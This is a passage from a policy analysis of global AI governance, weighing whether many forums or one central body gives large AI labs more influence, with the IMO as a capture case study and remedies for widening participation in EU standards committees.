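Some governments take part on both sides. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of safety institutes, which gives it a choice of partners and perhaps some bargaining power, but also adds two sets of meetings for its officials to prepare for.

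WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. The council can create working groups and admit other states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, but SESEC doesn't mention observer status for companies or non-profits. When WAICO was still a proposal, Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for formal structure. With a secretariat and a defined membership, it would now score about three, and a budget and voting rules would bring it to five.

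The organisation is not yet fully operational. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that in November 2026 China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement domestically. The organisation's main tasks are training, joint research and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it. It will also work on harmonising technical standards, according to RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states. SESEC points out that most members have limited technical abilities, and asks whether they will shape these standards or simply adopt China's.

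### What a vote is worth

Supporters of universal bodies argue that equal membership gives small states a say they could not get in a club. A recent vote supports their argument. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel by an overwhelming majority despite strong objections from the United States, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). At a summit, the same objections might have led the host to drop the idea.

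However, a vote in the Assembly cannot require an American lab to show the panel an unreleased model. Votes are also most useful at the end of a negotiation, after delegates have settled most of the wording. To change the wording, a state needs someone who understands the subject and can propose an alternative while the draft is still open.

Many governments lack technical experts, and officials in developing countries have few local engineers to consult. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack capacity in technical assessment, safety audits and standard-setting. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reported that he thought the rise of AI agents had widened the gap. His proposed remedies are less impartial than his diagnosis, because he praised China's training programmes and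 recommended open models, which Chinese companies supply. The UN AI Advisory Body had reached a similar diagnosis in 2024, when none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country.

The advisory body's consultations suggest that willingness to take part can far exceed the capacity to do so. Its call for experts drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, but its 250 or so written submissions came from only 43. These figures are not strictly comparable, because nominating someone is easier than writing a submission and some people may have preferred to speak at a meeting. Still, anyone could make a written submission, and less than a quarter of the UN's members were represented.

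UN members also have to be represented in more than one body. In early 2024, 44 of the 57 UN entities surveyed replied, and together they reported 50 documents on AI governance. Each agency deals with a different part of government. UNESCO usually writes to the education or culture ministry, the International Telecommunication Union to the telecommunications ministry, and the International Labour Organization to the labour ministry. If a country has only two AI officials, an invitation may therefore never reach the ministry where they work.

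### Acting through regional and other groups

Small states can partly make up for having few AI officials by working together. If five ministries with two AI officials each divided the forums among themselves, they could follow 20 in total, while each ministry alone could follow four. Developing countries won the Doha Declaration by working together in a similar way.

In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, made a single joint statement. A group of states that promotes training and access to AI made another. EJIL: Talk! found that access to AI was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might produce commitments. Capacity-building was also one of the meeting's four official themes, two years after the advisory body had complained that the main initiatives neglected it. This suggests that developing countries have had some collective influence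 over the agenda. But China and India both want these countries' support, so larger states had their own reasons to promote capacity-building.

A joint statement also leaves out some members' positions. The Group of 77 and China's statement did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, which belongs to the group, called in its own statement for AI "grounded in international human rights law", as the EU and Australia did. If a small state disagrees with its group, it has to write and defend a separate position, which requires the staff that the group was supposed to save. A member that cannot do so will appear to agree with what the group's drafters wrote.

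A large group of countries cannot necessarily persuade a powerful state that wants nothing from it. The 58 countries behind the Paris statement could not persuade the United States to sign, whereas the coalition at Doha could withhold its agreement to a round of trade talks. Developing countries have less to bargain with over the safety of frontier models, since most of the companies that build them are American or Chinese. They have markets, data and minerals that those companies want, but no AI forum has yet brought all of these into one negotiation.

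There is little direct evidence of a regional group changing an AI text. Natorski quotes the 2025 Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which describes the technology's "transformative potential" in much the same terms as the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact. African governments may have borrowed the language, or they may have helped write it in New York and then reused it. Comparing the compact's early drafts with each group's proposals would help show which.

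## Would one central body spread influence more widely?

Small governments and non-profits struggle to follow many forums, but a single forum would not necessarily serve them better, because large labs would find it easier to follow too. Testing the claim that decentralisation concentrates influence in large labs requires comparing decentralised governance with centralised governance, and most of the evidence on AI covers only the first.

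### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the claim rests on five premises:

1. The number of forums that matter has grown.
2. Each forum has a fixed cost, which an organisation must pay before it can contribute anything.
3. Large labs can pay that cost in many forums, and most other organisations cannot.
4. Being present in a forum brings influence over its decisions.
5. Large labs would have less influence over a single central body.

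The number of forums has clearly grown, although only a few of them produce texts with legal force. Following each forum takes a minimum amount of work, and labs have far more staff and money for this. But OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the record of Europe's standards committees, so a lab that can afford to attend may still stay away. The Frontier Model Forum would reject a consumer group however much money it had. The last two premises are much less certain.

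### Whether presence brings influence

Delegates who regularly attend hear objections early and can suggest wording while a draft is still open. Yet Huawei employs many IETF authors, and its drafts still have no clear advantage. Companies' large presence on two committees also did not get ISO/IEC 42001 accepted for the AI Act. Access Now, a digital rights group, had a similar experience in the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded with non-profits and academics. The group resigned in 2020 after concluding that the partnership had failed to change its member companies' attitudes, according to *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024).

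Influence can also spread to forums that a lab never attends. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) describes how voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from the main developers of AI models in 2023 became the basis for the G7's Hiroshima principles and code of conduct. Another 49 governments then joined a group that supports the code, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they follow it. A lab that helped word the original commitments could have influenced all of these later efforts through one negotiation. The paper does not show which words came from the companies, but the example suggests that arriving early in the right forum can matter more than attending all of them.

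Presence may also result from influence. If a summit's host invites a lab because no agreement would work without it, the lab had influence before it was invited.

### Two opposite effects on capture

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) ask what the history of trade, environmental and other agreements implies for AI. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and weigh six considerations.

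| Consideration | Favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the WTO |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of environmental agreements each require meetings, monitoring and reports |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | Trade talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 countries from 1986 |
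| Wide membership or strict rules | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved patent rules to the WTO; campaigners moved a landmine ban to a new treaty |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

The risk of capture is used to argue both for and against a central body. Cihon and colleagues argue that meetings in many places at once burden civil society heavily and could exclude many groups altogether. Companies would still attend and share their expertise, but without critics to check them, the risk of capture would grow. Powerful actors are also better able to send someone to every forum. On the other hand, a single body gives lobbyists one target, which makes lobbying cheaper and capture easier.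 A failure there would also affect every subject the body covers, whereas several separate institutions would all have to fail at once to do as much damage.

These effects work in opposite directions because centralisation saves money for both non-profits and labs. A non-profit that can afford to attend only one forum no longer misses most of the decisions. But a lab can put its whole policy team into that forum, and a win there applies everywhere. With many forums, the lab faces weaker opposition in each but may have to win the same argument repeatedly.

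An invented example helps show what determines which of the two effects is stronger. Suppose labs want to remove a strict testing requirement. They have a 30% chance of succeeding in a single, well-attended body. If five forums consider the same requirement, fewer critics attend each one, and the labs' chance in each rises to 60%.

| Chance that the labs succeed | One body | Five forums |
|---|---|---|
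| In any given forum | 30% | 60% |
| In every forum | 30% | 8% |
| In at least one forum | 30% | 99% |

If a lab must obey the rules of all five forums, it has to defeat the requirement in every one to escape it. The chance of that is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 8%, so the five forums restrain the labs better than one body would. If the lab may choose which of five voluntary frameworks to follow, it needs only one of them to be lenient, which is almost certain. Both situations occur in AI governance. A company selling a high-risk system in Europe cannot follow the G7's code instead of the AI Act, but a developer choosing a voluntary framework for managing risk has several options.

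The example assumes the result in one forum does not affect the others. In practice, the same lab staff make the same arguments in several places, and forums copy each other's texts. If the five forums always reached the same decision, the labs would have a 60% chance of winning in all of them, and the single body would restrain them better even where every rule applied.

The advantage of a single body also depends on whether following it takes fewer resources than following many separate forums. It may not if the organisation is large, because it can have dozens of committees, and a non-profit with one delegate would still miss most of the meetings. The non-profit would, however, have to learn only one set of procedures.

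Cihon and colleagues expect that a central body with strict rules would have to restrict its membership, and that it could include everyone only by giving up power. A weak body would offer little to labs that captured it, but also little to small countries that joined.

Cihon and colleagues do not estimate which effect on capture is larger. They conclude that a well-designed central body could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. In the meantime, they recommend monitoring whether existing institutions contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps in the rules.

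### The case for several institutions

In their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick give three reasons for dividing the work. Governments need to make progress on several tasks at once, such as understanding the science, widening access to AI and limiting its military uses. Each task may need different members, since some require nearly every government and others only work among a few that trust each other. Separate institutions can also make progress through voluntary agreements while a treaty remains out of reach. They also acknowledge two drawbacks. With nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and dissatisfied governments can go elsewhere or set up rival bodies.

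Kerry and colleagues are more enthusiastic, comparing AI governance to the internet, where traffic can take another route if one connection fails. If talks stall in one forum, governments can continue in another, and overlapping efforts act as experiments that show which approach works. They think it is premature to consolidate AI governance and expect bureaucracy and geopolitical tension to slow a larger, more centralised structure. They do want wider access to standards bodies, especially for poorer countries. But a company that dislikes the answer it got in one forum can also turn to another, which their comparison with the internet leaves out. Meta and Microsoft are donors to the Brookings Institution, which published the article, and Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donor members of the Centre for European Policy Studies, where one of its authors works. Both institutions say that donors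 do not influence their findings.

Roberts and colleagues deal with capture most directly. They judge institutions by whether they help governments coordinate and whether they make decisions democratically. A new UN body would have a strong mandate from its member states. But they think companies would be more likely to capture a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) than the IAEA itself, because AI companies have such strong commercial reasons to influence the rules. They would rather strengthen the links between existing institutions, with the OECD temporarily supplying shared expert advice.

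They admit that their preferred arrangement could leave poorer civil society groups unable to attend several forums. They also cite research on financial regulation, which found that civil society opposed proposals less often when the proposals were more technical. A single body would have this problem too, since bringing the technical committees together would not make their drafts easier to understand.

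Much of this case concerns speed and political feasibility. A network could be the fastest arrangement and still give labs more influence than a central body would. The prediction about an IAEA for AI concerns influence, but it compares that body with the nuclear agency, not with today's forums.

### Companies inside the International Maritime Organization

Klein and Patrick note that people who want a global AI regulator often want to model it on the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping. A majority of IMO members can adopt rules that other countries enforce even against ships from states that objected. In 2011, for example, the IMO voted for energy-efficiency rules despite fierce resistance from China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia.

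Six years later InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate lobbying on climate, accused the shipping industry of capturing the IMO. Its report *Corporate Capture of the IMO* (2017) found that business interests partly represented 31% of the countries at a recent meeting of the agency's environment committee. DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* (2017) gives the count as 31 out of 100. InfluenceMap also accused three trade associations of working to delay climate rules.

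One of the three, the World Shipping Council, said the report "seriously misrepresents" its approach and pointed to proposals it had co-sponsored to cut emissions, according to the trade news site The Loadstar. The IMO's secretary-general, Kitack Lim, answered that each country decides who sits on its own delegation, the Nigerian shipping news site Ships & Ports reported. Company employees get in because countries are free to put them on their delegations.

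Psaraftis and Kontovas, in *Influence and transparency at the IMO*, examined the committee's meeting in April 2018, drawing partly on their own experience of its work. The IMO has no rules on who may join a national delegation, and a delegate need not even be a citizen of the country. Several organisations used this freedom:

| Organisation | Delegations its people joined | People |
|---|---|---|
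| DNV GL, which certifies ships | Germany (4), Norway (4), the certifiers' association (2) | 10 |
| Korean Register, which also certifies ships | South Korea (5), the certifiers' association (5) | 10 |
| Japanese Shipowners' Association | Japan | 7 |
| Vale, a mining company | Brazil | 5 |
| Maersk, a shipping company | Denmark | 4 |

Multinationals can do much the same at JTC 21 by joining several national standards bodies, so centralisation alone does not prevent a company from being represented more than once. The IMO's list of delegates also does not always show who employs them. One certifier's employee was listed only as a representative of a professional association.

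Attending the IMO is also expensive. Psaraftis and Kontovas estimate that sending more than 40 people from Japan to London for one week costs about $150,000. The IMO has five main committees, as well as subcommittees and working groups that meet at the same time. Between 2016 and 2019, it also held five extra meetings on greenhouse gases alone.

Still, having a single forum let environmental groups concentrate their staff on one meeting. They and their allies sent 29 people under the name of the Clean Shipping Coalition, the largest delegation of any observer organisation. Among the 20 countries and territories with the largest fleets, only Japan sent more. Industry still outnumbered the environmental groups, since eight shipowners' associations together sent about 50 people, not counting the shipowners in national delegations.

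The April 2018 meeting adopted the IMO's first climate strategy, which aimed to cut shipping's total emissions by at least half between 2008 and 2050. Psaraftis and Kontovas think the rules on delegations may unduly favour some interests, but they found no evidence of a coordinated attempt to delay climate action. They also object that InfluenceMap scored technical doubts about a measure as opposition to cutting emissions. They present their findings as conjectures, and suggest that progress may have been slow because influence was divided among so many interests.

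In *Breaking Through*, Prehn (2025) disputes the capture account more strongly. He studied three negotiations, on ballast water and greenhouse gases, and concluded that the chair was the most influential person on controversial issues. The chair chooses which options the committee considers and when it decides, but cannot force through an unpopular option. Some results matched no delegation's preferences. Prehn attributes slow progress on the environment largely to most governments' wish to protect trade. He had taken part in IMO negotiations for many years and once worked for a Danish maritime industry association, so he knows the process unusually well but is not a detached observer.

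The IMO case weakens the premise that labs would have less influence over a central body, because companies can enter such a body in large numbers if its rules allow it. But it does not show that shipping companies would have had less influence over several smaller agencies. An AI agency might also be easier to capture than the IMO, since a handful of labs could coordinate more easily than shipowners, shipbuilders and certifiers, whose interests differ.

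### Other explanations for the labs' influence

Labs may be influential mainly because they control the models, however many forums there are. Klein and Patrick point out that even a central scientific body would have to negotiate with companies for access to their latest systems, and might need many industry experts among its authors. Roberts and colleagues think a central regulator would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. If they are right, merging ten forums into one body without such powers would leave the labs' main advantage intact, while a single national regulator that could demand access might reduce it considerably.

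Investment gives labs a similar advantage. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate of $763 billion of AI investment in the United States, compared with $97 billion in China and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. Governments that want data centres and jobs have a reason to listen to AI companies in any forum. If labs' influence comes from investment or from their models, they should do well even in forums they rarely attend, whereas if it comes from attendance, they should do best where few others can afford to go. Researchers could test these predictions by looking at how labs fare in poorly attended forums that do not need their models or money.

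Companies in the same industry also disagree with each other. InfluenceMap named Maersk as an exception to the shipping industry's resistance, and Sweden's Stena Line later took a similar position. Among AI developers, Meta refused to sign an EU code that most of its competitors accepted. A single body would bring such rivals together, where they could contradict each other's technical claims in front of officials. With many forums, each company can spend more time in those that suit it. When the labs agree, as on protecting trade secrets, their numbers would strengthen their position in either arrangement.

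Governments may also choose forums to suit their own interests. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. Cihon and colleagues report that the United States vetoed it in the G7 and that the negotiations moved to the OECD. In 2024 the UN's members rejected a proposed AI fund managed by the UN Secretariat, and their Global Digital Compact left out a proposed UN body to coordinate standards. Kerry and colleagues attribute the fund's rejection to competing views of the UN's role and to tension between the United States, China and others. They expect political and economic interests to keep affecting which forums governments use.

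There is some evidence that companies choose forums too. Cihon and colleagues observed that leading firms joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. They consider it plausible but unproven that the firms gained influence by being selective. Roberts and colleagues add that four international bodies write AI standards, which lets companies choose the one that suits them.

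A government's choice is hard to distinguish from a company's when both want the same thing, so cases where they disagree are more informative. For instance, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight for their planned standards authority, but the Trump administration did not give it to them.

### Measures of influence

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Who was present | It misses colleagues in other delegations and says nothing about results |
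| Drafting and chairing roles | Who chose the first wording, the options or the timing | The person may not have acted in their employer's interest |
| Text adopted | Whose proposals survived | Others may have wanted the same text anyway |
| Proposals blocked | Who could prevent a decision | Nobody records the proposals that people never made |

The measures can differ widely for the same participant. Greece controls the world's largest fleet but sent only ten people to the 2018 meeting, four of them from its shipowners' union. It ranked 18th for documents submitted to the IMO since 2010, among the 47 countries and organisations that Psaraftis and Kontovas compared. Yet in 2004, after Greece intervened, the IMO reversed a decision to require double hulls on bulk carriers, a success that counts of seats and submissions would not show.

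The certifiers' association has only observer status, but it ranked fourth for submissions, behind the United States, Japan and Germany. The ranking is good evidence of effort and expertise, but it does not show how many of the association's proposals became rules. Psaraftis and Kontovas gave every sponsor of a joint submission equal credit because the records did not show who had started it.

Proposals that are blocked before anyone makes them are the hardest to study. The negotiators who avoided trade measures for fear of the WTO left no defeated proposal to count. An official may also leave a strict testing rule out of a first draft because the labs would object. Researchers could find such omissions through interviews and early internal drafts, but not in published texts.

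Measuring influence by results also requires knowing what each participant wanted beforehand. Tallberg and colleagues therefore list non-state actors' interests as a separate question from their access, participation and influence. The adoption of outside testing is not a defeat for a lab that already supports it. Companies may also ask for more than they expect to get, so a compromise can look like a loss even when it is close to what they wanted.

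### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would compare many forums and one body on the same question, such as whether a developer must let outsiders test a model before release. The arrangements would need similar legal powers. Otherwise a strong regulator might appear to resist capture better than a group of voluntary forums only because companies can ignore the forums. Researchers would also need to:

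- record what labs, governments and non-profits want before negotiations begin;
- count everyone who works for an organisation, including those in national delegations;
- give more weight to decisions that change what labs actually do;
- follow each rule until companies apply it, since an exception can undo a strict text.

Governments had reasons for giving some subjects to one body and others to many, so historical comparisons between the two can mislead. Cihon and colleagues point out that the IMF and the World Bank had American support and may simply have formalised existing power. If strong states allow centralisation mainly where they expect to control the result, central bodies will look easier to capture than ones created for other reasons would be. Shipping and AI also differ in how many companies dominate the field, so comparing the IMO with today's AI forums would mix the effect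 of centralisation with the effect of industry concentration.

Mergers offer a better comparison because the subject stays the same. When the Global Partnership on AI joined the OECD's programme in 2024, two sets of meetings became one. Researchers could check whether non-profits then took part more and got more of their proposals into the final texts. Neither body could bind a lab, however, so researchers would learn more about the burden of taking part than about capture.

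The comparison should also use a central body that governments might realistically create. An ideal agency with universal membership, open records and the power to inspect models would probably restrain labs better than the present forums do. But if the governments that host the labs would agree only to a weak agency with company employees in its delegations, the existing forums should be compared with that weak agency.

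## Ways to widen participation and what is known of their effects

Governments are unlikely to replace the existing forums with one central body soon, so most practical proposals try to make those forums easier to take part in. Each remedy lowers a particular barrier and is of little use to people who still face another. For example, a travel grant does little for an expert who has no vote.

| Remedy | Barrier it lowers | Likely effect |
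|---|---|---|
| Grants and fellowships | Lack of money and staff | More presence; influence only if the money lasts for years |
| Joint representatives, newsletters | Lack of staff and procedural knowledge | Mostly more presence |
| Publishing experts' employers and clients | Hidden interests | No extra presence, but could change how a committee weighs comments |
| Limits on seats per company | Unequal numbers | A small change in presence |
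| Votes for societal organisations | Lack of formal power | Could change outcomes directly |
| Fewer forums | Lack of staff | More presence in each forum; influence depends on which forum remains |

The last column is a judgement, because most of the evidence consists of counts of grants, members or meetings, and little of it shows how a text changed.

### Paying participants

The EU funds four organisations to represent groups that might otherwise be missing from standards committees: ANEC for consumers, the Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and Small Business Standards (SBS). The table shows each organisation's average yearly grant, as reported by the European Commission in its reply to the Ombudsman, and the number of technical bodies it could follow in 2025, as counted by CEN.

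| Organisation | Average yearly grant | CEN technical bodies, 2025 | Grant per body |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | €1.37 million | 215 | about €6,400 |
| ECOS | €833,000 | 236 | about €3,500 |
| ETUC | €366,000 | 58 | about €6,300 |
| SBS | €1.65 million | 212 | about €7,800 |

ANEC, ECOS and ETUC receive operating grants towards their general costs, while SBS receives action grants for specific projects. The grants cover standards work in every field, as well as policy work and publicity. If a year of one person's work costs €150,000, each grant pays for one to three weeks of work per technical body, compared with the half a year per forum assumed in the worked example.

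The organisations therefore have to choose where to take part. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, but the Commission describes ECOS as less active on AI, apparently following the drafts without joining the technical discussions. The four grants total about €4.2 million a year, less than half of what Meta alone declares for lobbying the EU.

In June 2025 the Commission published an evaluation of the 2012 regulation that governs European standards. It found that funding for the four organisations had grown between 2015 and 2023 and offset most of their costs. They had also done more of everything the grants pay for, including technical work in committees. But they still found it hard to contribute to international standards, and thought that patchy participation at national level weakened their influence in Europe. The main difficulties were:

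- the length of the process and the cost of following it;
- the way European and national standards bodies govern themselves;
- a lack of awareness and skills in standardisation.

These findings are good evidence that grants increase attendance, but weaker evidence about influence, because a rise in meetings attended does not show that any standard changed. The Commission also funds the system it was evaluating.

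ANEC (2025) calculates that its EU funding is still about €400,000 lower in real terms than in 2007, although its work covers more subjects. This is less favourable than the Commission's figure, but both can be right, since they start from different years and the Commission's covers all four organisations.

The main objection to public grants is that recipients come to depend on the funder. The Commission requests the standards, judges the results and pays some of the people who might criticise both. A group that expects to apply again next year may hesitate to criticise the Commission's timetable. Longer grants would reduce this risk. ECOS (2025) has asked for stable funding, though its argument was about making participation meaningful, not about independence.

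EU grants also do not cover participation in the national standards bodies, which have the votes. Consumer groups usually need national money to join them. In Britain, the standards body and the government support a network of 50 consumer representatives. Public money covers their travel and accommodation and helps with training and research. Bulgaria's standards body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join in 2025, but the organisation declined because it could not afford to. A modest grant to a consumer group in Sofia might therefore influence a vote more than a larger grant to one in Brussels, if the Sofia group's expert could persuade the rest of the national committee.

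Fellowships pay individuals instead of organisations. ICANN pays for newcomers, mainly from poorer regions, to attend its meetings, and the Internet Society has paid for similar visits to IETF meetings. Both have also paired newcomers with experienced participants, which helps them learn the procedures.

However, visits are short compared with the work. An IETF standard typically takes more than three years, so one funded trip covers about a tenth of the plenary meetings in that time. It is hard to find good evidence on whether fellows stay active after the funding ends. A study could test this by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, and checking three years later who was still submitting drafts or chairing groups. Counting former fellows who still attend would not be enough, because programmes tend to choose keen people who might have come anyway.

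Much of the money and training from international "capacity-building" funds is meant to help countries use AI. That may be what many governments want most, but a country can gain computing power and trained programmers and still lack an official who can amend a draft on safety testing. A company's fund, such as Google's for AI training, can do a great deal of good but can also make recipients reluctant to argue with the company in a forum.

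A fund that aims to widen participation in governance would have to pay for less visible things, such as a five-year salaried post in a ministry. It should also report how many of the officials it funded were still working on AI policy at the end of the five years, and whether a forum had adopted anything they proposed.

### Sharing the work

Organisations that cannot get more money can divide the work among themselves. The British consumer network, which dates from 1951, does this through a steering group that decides which standards should have a representative, based on how much harm consumers could suffer and whether the network could make a difference. Austria has created a joint representative by law. Since January 2023, a specialist agency has followed draft standards on behalf of consumers and people with disabilities.

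ANEC has tried something similar for AI with money from the European AI & Society Fund. ETUC's newsletter of June 2025 reported that ANEC's AI task force had nine members from eight countries, including Germany, Spain and Bulgaria. ANEC trains the members to join the national committees that follow JTC 21, and they help ANEC's experts write comments that consumer groups can use in their own countries.

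The task force makes good use of scarce expertise, because one specialist's analysis can reach eight national committees. Large companies already gain this advantage by placing employees in several countries. But one trained person on a national committee can easily lose the argument there. Counting the members who joined a committee would show whether the project had increased presence. Measuring its influence would require finding out whether the comments changed the positions that national bodies took.

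Joint representation also has a drawback, because members have to accept positions they would not have written themselves, as Uruguay found with the Group of 77 and China's statement at the UN dialogue. A consumer representative may have to choose between cheaper products and stricter tests, and the consumers they represent may never hear about the choice.

Newsletters are the cheapest way to share work. A JTC 21 task group proposed by SBS and ETUC has met since January 2023, and by February 2026 it had helped to produce ten issues of an inclusiveness newsletter. The June 2025 issue summarised a four-day plenary in Norway, attended by more than 160 people, in a few pages on which drafts were about to go to a ballot. It also covered recent work at SC 42, the global committee. A group with one part-time policy officer could use the newsletter to decide which draft to read.

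The newsletter has more subscribers than the committee has experts. But confidentiality rules prevent it from including details of drafts, so readers have to ask their national standards body for those. Readers can learn from the newsletter when to act, but they still need the time and knowledge to do so. The subscriber count also does not show how many readers sent a comment.

The same task group has also helped outsiders speak to the people drafting the standards. In April 2025 it and the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, held an online workshop on the draft risk management standard for selected civil society groups from several countries. The project's editors presented the standard's structure, and the groups could give their views while the text was still open to change. A workshop like this is more likely to affect a standard than a newsletter is, although whoever draws up the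 invitation list decides who can take part. Publishing the groups' suggestions beside the next draft would show whether the editors used any.

### Publishing who people work for

Changing the rules requires less money than providing grants, but more agreement from those who benefit from the current rules. The simplest change would be to publish each expert's employer, which even JTC 21's internal platform does not show.

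Publishing each expert's employer could change outcomes, even though it would not bring in more consumer experts. A chair who sees the same comment from four countries may treat it differently after learning that one company employs all four experts. Researchers could also count participants by employer, as they already can at the IETF.

Consultants would have to name their clients too, or companies could avoid the rule by hiring them. American lobbying records already name lobbyists' clients. Consultants may object that their contracts are confidential, or that they joined a committee out of personal interest. Limiting the rule to clients who pay for the standards work or have a direct stake in it could address the second objection, but somebody would have to check the declarations.

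In its complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules for standards bodies on the balance of members, conflicts of interest and transparency. It modelled them on the rules for the Commission's expert groups, which advise officials on new laws and policies. The Commission replied that its experts must declare that they have no conflict of interest and report any that arises later. It said that if JTC 21 applied that rule, companies that provide AI systems could not take part, "depriving the standardisation process of much needed technical industry expertise".

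This is a strong objection to banning experts with conflicts of interest but a weak one to identifying them, because JTC 21 could print "Microsoft" beside a name without asking anyone to leave. On disclosure, the Commission said that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It also argued that private organisations set their own internal rules. The business-model concern makes more sense for draft texts, which resemble the standards the two organisations sell, than for a list of members.

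The European Commission has some influence over CEN and CENELEC. Its request for AI standards requires them to report every six months, including on how they have helped small businesses and societal groups take part. In a future request, the Commission could also require a breakdown of participants by employer or sector, which would fit the Ombudsman's call for more transparency.

### Limiting seats and sharing votes

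The UN's scientific panel already limits how many of its members may share a nationality or an affiliation. A single General Assembly resolution can impose this limit because the Secretary-General proposes all the members. JTC 21's experts come from many national bodies, which would have to tell each other where their experts work before they could apply a similar limit.

Limiting each company to one seat might change little. Cutting Microsoft, IBM, Huawei, Amazon and Google to one seat each would remove ten of the 143 people Corporate Europe Observatory counted.

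| Group | As counted | With one seat for each of the five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 (38%) | 44 (33%) |
| Consultancies | 24 (17%) | 24 (18%) |
| Everyone else | 65 (45%) | 65 (49%) |
| Total | 143 | 133 |

If the number of participants from each company were limited, companies and consultancies would still have a narrow majority, with their share falling from 55% to 51%. The limit would do more to stop colleagues from supporting each other's comments across several countries, but a company could replace some of them with consultants. It would also exclude people with technical knowledge, perhaps including the only person who understood a particular test. Limiting how many of a company's people can hold office or edit standards might preserve more expertise and affect the text more.

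Votes would give societal organisations the most direct influence. At present, ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and SBS can submit a formal opinion on a draft. The first three have had this right since 2017, and SBS gained it in September 2024. The committee must consider the opinion and give feedback, especially if the opinion is unfavourable. CEN received 57 opinions in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Of these, 38 were favourable, 15 were unfavourable and four were abstentions.

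Fifteen objections in a year is a small number across every field from packaging to AI. The organisations may have settled many problems earlier, or they may have lacked the staff to read more drafts. The totals do not include how often a committee changed its text after an objection, so they are not enough to judge whether the right has much effect.

If each of the four had one vote beside CEN's 34 national members, together they would hold about a tenth of the votes, or less where votes are weighted by population. They could still decide a close ballot. The main objection is that national bodies are already supposed to represent consumers, workers and small firms, so these groups would be represented twice. This objection is weaker where a national committee has no such members. In *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, a summary published by CEN-CENELEC, ANEC says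 that public-interest representation remains limited in many national committees.

ECOS proposes looking for alternatives to traditional voting to offset civil society's limited representation. One possibility is to let an unfavourable opinion trigger another round of discussion. That would give a small organisation some bargaining power without a veto, but it could further delay a standard that is already late.

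Several national bodies reserve places for particular groups on their governing councils. Hungary's council has a set number of seats for each type of stakeholder, and North Macedonia's keeps at least one of its nine seats for small businesses. According to CEN, small businesses have some representation at this level in 88% of its members. But councils set priorities and budgets, and few will debate what counts as an acceptable risk in an AI system, so a reserved seat may not change any standard.

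### The proposed EU regulation

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012. It would give European and national standards bodies stronger duties to ensure that small businesses, civil society, universities and public authorities can take part effectively, and would set new transparency and accountability requirements for those bodies. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) also describes free online collections of the standards written under EU law. Free access will help people who have to follow a standard more than those who want to change it, because it comes after the text is final.

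The Commission expects its changes to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. If following a standard takes half a staff-year each year, following it from start to finish would take two staff-years instead of three. This could help small groups more than a grant of the same value, because they would not have to apply for it. However, a shorter process leaves less time to learn about a draft and find an expert. ANEC warns that speed must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality.

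The groups that the proposal should help differ in their views of it. Adach (2026), writing for OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. OpenForum Europe has long campaigned for a system that suits software better. SMEunited, a small-business association, fears that the proposal would reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation, according to its press release in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). In December, SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with SMEunited and a builders' confederation, welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of small firms.

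The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. A duty to ensure "effective" participation will have little effect unless someone can measure participation and act when a standards body falls short. The final wording on transparency could matter more than the wording on participation, because outsiders need to know who the participants are to check which of them take part effectively.

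### Reducing the number of forums

Merging forums reduces the staff time needed to follow them. Under the worked example's assumptions, the Global Partnership on AI's merger with the OECD's programme freed half a staff-year for any organisation that had followed both. That is a third of the policy staff time at the example's NGO and a fortieth at its lab.

Merging two forums makes little difference when there are many. In the example, the labs held 76.9% of the seats with 40 forums and would hold 76.5% with 39. Their share would fall to 62.5% with 20 forums and 50% with 12. Governments would therefore have to merge many forums to change the balance much, and each merger requires some institution to give up its independence.

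A merger can also remove the forum that was easiest for outsiders to enter. The Global Partnership moved into the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, so the merger's effect on participation depends on how much say the OECD gives to partners from outside its membership. A non-profit that could speak at the old forum but only listen at the new one would be worse off, even with fewer meetings to attend.

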